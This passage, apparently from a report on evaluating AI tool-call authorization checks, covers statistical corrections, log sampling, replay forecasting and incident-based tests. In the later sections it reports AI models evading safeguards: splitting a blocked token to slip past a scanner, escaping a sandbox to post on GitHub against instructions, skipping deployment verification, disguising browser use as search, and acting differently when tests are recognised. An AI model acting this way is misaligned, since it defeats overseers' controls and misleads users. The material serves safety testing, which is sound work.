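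In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the human labels are a random sample. Their formulas and those of Lee and colleagues also show that a judge may help little when dangerous calls are rare. The table applies these formulas to the judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, assuming a true share of 0.57%, 100,000 model labels and 2,000 human labels.

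| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.33 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.71 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.63 |
| PPI++ | ±0.30 |

The judge's many false flags add so much noise that two of the three corrections give worse estimates than ignoring the judge. The third, PPI++, improves the estimate only as much as about 20% more human labels would. Lee and colleagues derive when a judge corrected with Rogan–Gladen gives a better estimate than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with 98% sensitivity and specificity helps only if more than about 2% of calls are dangerous. If 1 in 1,000 calls were dangerous, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 99.9%.

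Most published uses of these methods estimate quantities closer to one half, where a judge can help more. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that the correction reduced bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied. However, none of the seven judges they assessed would have given more precise estimates than human labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used about 55,000 such comparisons and found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences 68% of the time. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), the intervals for prediction-powered rankings of models on three benchmarks covered the truth 89% to 95% of the time, with true labels for only 5% of the items.

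A judge can also be reliable on some strata and poor on others. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the method within each stratum and combine the results, weighting each by the stratum's share of real use. They show that, with large samples, this is at least as precise as PPI++ without strata. For tool calls, a tester could rely on the judge for file reads, where it seldom errs, and on people for shell commands.

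For PPI++, the human labels must come from the log itself. If the tester used a hand-built set in which half the calls are dangerous, the same judge would flag 46% of it, 4 points too few. Adding those 4 points to the log's 2.5% would give 6.5%, more than eleven times the true share. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.57% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets, but hand-built cases often violate that assumption. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a random sample of logged calls, while Rogan–Gladen is the only one of these corrections that can use hand-built cases.

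Calls that people labelled because of a complaint are not a random sample either. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work in this area assumes that evaluators choose what to label without regard to earlier results. Lee and colleagues also assume that people agree on the right label or have a rule for settling disagreements. None of these methods can correct for calls where people disagree about what the user authorized.

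### Reporting results that others can reweight

A single weighted error rate applies only to users whose mix of calls matches the weights. If a developer publishes results for each stratum, other organisations can apply their own weights. In the three-stratum example, a coding team with the 60/35/5 split would expect a false positive rate of 0.95%. A sales team whose benign calls are 40% reads, 10% edits and 50% external actions would expect 6.1%.

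The sales team also needs the counts, because "12%" alone doesn't show the margin of error. With 12 blocks in 100 external actions, that margin is about 6 percentage points, so the team's estimate has a margin of about 3. The developer should also state how it defined the strata, which weights it used for its headline figure, and where those weights came from. The definitions should be specific enough for a reader to tell, for example, whether a download counts as an external action.

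If a model supplied the labels, readers need to know its sensitivity and specificity, how many human labels those estimates rest on, and how the tester chose the calls that people labelled. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* with a confidence interval for each model in a comparison, along with the difference between the two values. If the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero, that is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that doing so is safe.

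Anthropic reports separate miss rates for synthetic leaks and overeager actions, which allows some reweighting of this kind. But it reports a single false positive rate, 0.4%, for all 10,000 logged calls, so a company whose assistant mainly sends email cannot adjust that rate to its own mix of calls.

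## Building test sets from observed use

A company with its own logs can draw test cases from the calls its assistants made, so that routine and unusual calls appear in the same proportions as in real use without reweighting. But a random sample of ordinary size will contain few or no dangerous actions.

### From a log to a test set

The tester first decides which calls the results should cover, such as every call in customers' sessions during September. A log limited to calls that reached the check would miss failures like the 51 file edits in AmPermBench that bypassed auto mode's classifier.

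The tester also chooses whether to sample single calls or whole sessions. Single calls work well for measuring a false positive rate, but some dangers are visible only across a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its authentication token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. A labeller who saw only one of those steps might call it benign, so each sampled call should come with the rest of its session.

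The tester then samples calls at random. Calls from the same session resemble each other, so 2,000 calls from 2,000 sessions usually give more information than 20 calls from each of 100 sessions. If the tester takes one call per session, sessions with more calls need a proportionally higher chance of selection.

Removing private data can destroy information a labeller needs. If the tester replaces both "Alex" and "Sam" with "[NAME]", the labeller can't tell whose job the assistant cancelled. Consistent substitutes such as "Person A" and "Person B" avoid this, and a substitute for an email address can show whether the recipient works at the company. A fake password of the same form is better than a blank, which might reveal to the check that the data was altered. Any substitution could still change the check's verdict, so the tester should run the check on both the original and altered versions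 of some calls, inside the company's secure systems, and compare the results.

Labellers need the context the user had, including the full request, the list of jobs and their owners, and any company rules. This is often more than the check receives. Labellers should not see the check's verdict.

The tester can find more dangerous actions by oversampling suspicious calls, as long as every call has some chance of selection and the tester records that chance for weighting later. Written cases and incidents reported by employees can't be weighted this way, because written cases don't come from the log and no one knows the chance that an employee will notice and report an incident. Both belong in a separate part of the test set, with miss rates reported for each kind of case.

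Part of the set should stay hidden from the people who develop the check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that its tests of planted instructions came from the same data used to train the model, so they don't measure how well the model resists new attacks. Holding back whole projects and incidents, instead of random calls, keeps near-copies of the hidden cases out of the part developers can see.

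The test set also needs refreshing on a schedule, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several models. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Keeping some of the old cases helps the tester distinguish a change in the check from a change in use.

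### An audit of one million calls

Suppose a check handles one million calls, blocks 5,000 and allows 995,000. People label a random sample of 2,000 allowed calls and find one dangerous action. The estimated number of misses is:

995,000 × 1/2,000 ≈ 500

The 95% confidence interval for the number of dangerous actions the check missed runs from about 13 to 2,800. To estimate the false negative rate, the tester also needs to know how many dangerous actions the check caught. If the tester labels the blocked calls and finds that 1,000 were dangerous, the estimated rate is 500 missed out of 1,500, or 33%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to nearly 75%.

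The tester can use the same 2,000 labels more efficiently by having another model score the allowed calls for risk. In this invented example, people then label 1,000 calls from the 1% it scores riskiest and 1,000 from the rest.

| Allowed calls | Total | Labelled | Dangerous | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 9,950 | 1,000 | 40 | 398 | About 290 to 540 |
| Remaining 99% | 985,050 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 |

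The estimate for the riskiest calls is now fairly precise. But if the remaining calls included 3,000 misses, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Each labelled call in that group represents 985 others, so finding one dangerous call there would have raised the total estimate from about 400 to about 1,400.

Reducing the upper limit from 3,000 to 300 would take about 10,000 labels from the lower-risk group, and all of them would have to be benign. At a minute per call, the labeling would take about 167 hours. A better risk score might move nearly every dangerous action into the top 1%, but confirming that would still require labeling calls from the other 99%.

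The risk score should come from a source other than the check being tested. The check would probably give low scores to the cases it misses, and low-scoring cases are sampled at the lowest rate.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses logged conversations to forecast how an unreleased model will behave. Williams and colleagues sampled messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real traffic the same way to check the forecasts' accuracy. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

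According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that replay did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, giving the closer forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. Replay was more useful in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer forecast in 8 of them.

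The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. The biggest errors came mostly from differences between the replay system and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users asked.

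An authorization check is easier to replay than an assistant because it can judge a logged call without the call being run again. The tester only needs a saved copy of everything the check would have received.

Williams and colleagues evaluated assistants, not authorization checks. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests from logged Codex sessions, but those requests came from the assistant in use at the time. A developer could combine the two methods by having a new assistant continue logged sessions and giving its proposed calls to the check before any of them run. People would then label the calls, and the results would indicate how changing the assistant affects the check's error rates.

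Replay also makes it harder for an assistant to recognise a test. An assistant that recognises one may behave more cautiously than usual, leaving the tester with fewer oversteps to run the check on. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it said yes for 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

### Benchmarks of difficult production cases

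OpenAI also publishes results on difficult conversations from production in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. OpenAI chose cases that earlier models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The difference can be large, as the results for GPT-5.4 show.

| Category | Unsafe replies on difficult cases | Replay forecast, per 100,000 | Actual rate, per 100,000 |
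|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The benchmark's error rate was about 330 times the production rate for harassment and over 1,200 times for violence. The benchmark found no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, although some occurred in production. So no single conversion factor could turn these scores into production rates. Williams and colleagues tried a separate conversion for each category, fitted to earlier models, but replay still gave the closer forecast in 6 of 9 categories.

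The benchmark's difficult cases also predicted trends poorly. Production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 instances. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the benchmark did so in 7.

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI extended the difficult cases to tool-use tasks and graded the model's actions as well as its final reply. The card also reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the ChatGPT forecasts, both tests assess the assistant.

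A developer could build a similar benchmark from calls that an authorization check got wrong. The current check would then fail every case, and a new check with the same overall error rate would look like an improvement if it made different mistakes. A fair comparison would also include calls the current check got right.

### Finding weak spots with Clio

Clio is Anthropic's system for studying conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model summarises each conversation and omits private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations, and any whose description still contains private information.

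In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. This result doesn't show how well a test set built from Clio's groups would predict errors in later use.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which detect harmful conversations. For each group of similar conversations, they compared the classifiers' flagging rate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. The two measures correlated at 0.71, and the mismatches pointed to likely errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with résumés and questions about monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so a tester would still need people to confirm the errors.

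The same approach could identify groups of calls to sample separately when testing an authorization check. For example, if the check blocks many calls that delete temporary test files but an independent model rates those calls low-risk, the tester could label more of them. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for unexpected harms in sessions where Claude operated a computer, but they did not apply it to authorization checks.

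Discarding small groups protects privacy but can hide rare dangers. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. If the 500 misses in the audit were split evenly among 20 kinds, each kind would appear in at most 25 conversations, below that minimum. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum and restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

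### Cases built from incidents

A single real incident can be the model for many test cases. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment failed a safety check and the assistant retried it with an option that skipped verification. A tester could keep that command and vary the request, with the user explicitly asking to skip verification in one version and asking only for the deployment in another. The command would be benign in the first version and dangerous in the second, so a check that judges only how alarming the command looks would get one of them wrong.

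After the long-running model described earlier began working around its restrictions, OpenAI paused access to it and turned the observed failures into tests. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect.

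OpenAI then reran a small set of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. It also reports that improvements on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in deployment, but gives no figures for either result. The model did not necessarily repeat the original action in each rerun, so the old and new safeguards may have been tested on different actions.

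This is the OpenAI example closest to testing an authorization check, but the monitor judges sessions instead of single calls, which affects the labels. One low-severity miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before running. An authorization check has to decide before a command runs, so a tester would probably label that command dangerous.

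Trębacz and colleagues used a related method to measure Auto-review's misses, adding synthetic dangerous cases to existing data. They do not report whether the miss rate matched the rate in later use. A developer could also write dangerous calls for each tool in its logs, so that the cases at least involve tools people use. But neither incidents nor lists of tools show how often each danger occurs.

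### Limits of logs and replay

Outside researchers rarely have access to private logs. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether public data could replace those logs in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that ChatGPT users agreed to publish in 2023 and 2024. On average, the rates of misbehaviour were within about a factor of three of production rates.

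However, errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to work with tools, such as lying about tool use. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they have little in common with a long coding session. Public coding records such as AgentLogs would be a better match, but a developer would have to compare them with its private logs before outsiders could know how far to trust the public records.

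Consent rules also affect which users a log represents. For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, API traffic, Codex and any conversation with an attached file. People with confidential work are likely to be underrepresented, and they may allow an assistant to do less. A developer can compare aggregate statistics for consenting and other users, such as the share of shell commands, and adjust the weights, but this doesn't correct for any difference in what the two groups authorize. A company that will not share its logs could audit them and publish only the error rates.

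Replaying a whole session is harder than replaying a single decision, because the tools have to respond to whatever the new assistant does. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's employees. They had another model try to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and at first the simulations fooled it only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, the project's files, past tool responses and read-only network access.

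A realistic response from a simulator can still misstate a fact that authorization depends on, such as who owns a job. If the simulator lists Sam's job as Alex's, cancelling it becomes a benign call. A tester could reduce this risk by taking these facts from saved records and using the simulator only for the rest.

The check in use also affects what gets logged. If it blocks a command, the assistant may try a different one that it would not have tried had the first been allowed. When Claude Code runs without a user present, repeated blocks end the session and the log. A tester who replays the log with a different check can follow the session only up to the first call on which the two checks disagree. After that, the logged calls may not be the ones the assistant would have made under the new check.

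One remedy is to run the new check alongside the old one and record its verdicts without enforcing them. This measures its error rates on current calls but not how assistants would respond to its blocks. To measure those responses, the developer could enforce the new check in a small, randomly chosen share of sessions. Random assignment would also prevent the problem in Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval, where users chose the mode themselves.

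Past logs also can't represent tools that don't exist yet. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that forecasts will hold up after a model's capabilities change abruptly. A more persistent model can make old logs outdated even if its tools stay the same. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, so their logs would have contained nothing like the hour-long search for a way to post on GitHub.

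The developer of a new tool has to start with written cases and a limited, closely monitored release. Logged calls can then replace the written cases for common situations, but the written cases for rare harms have to stay.
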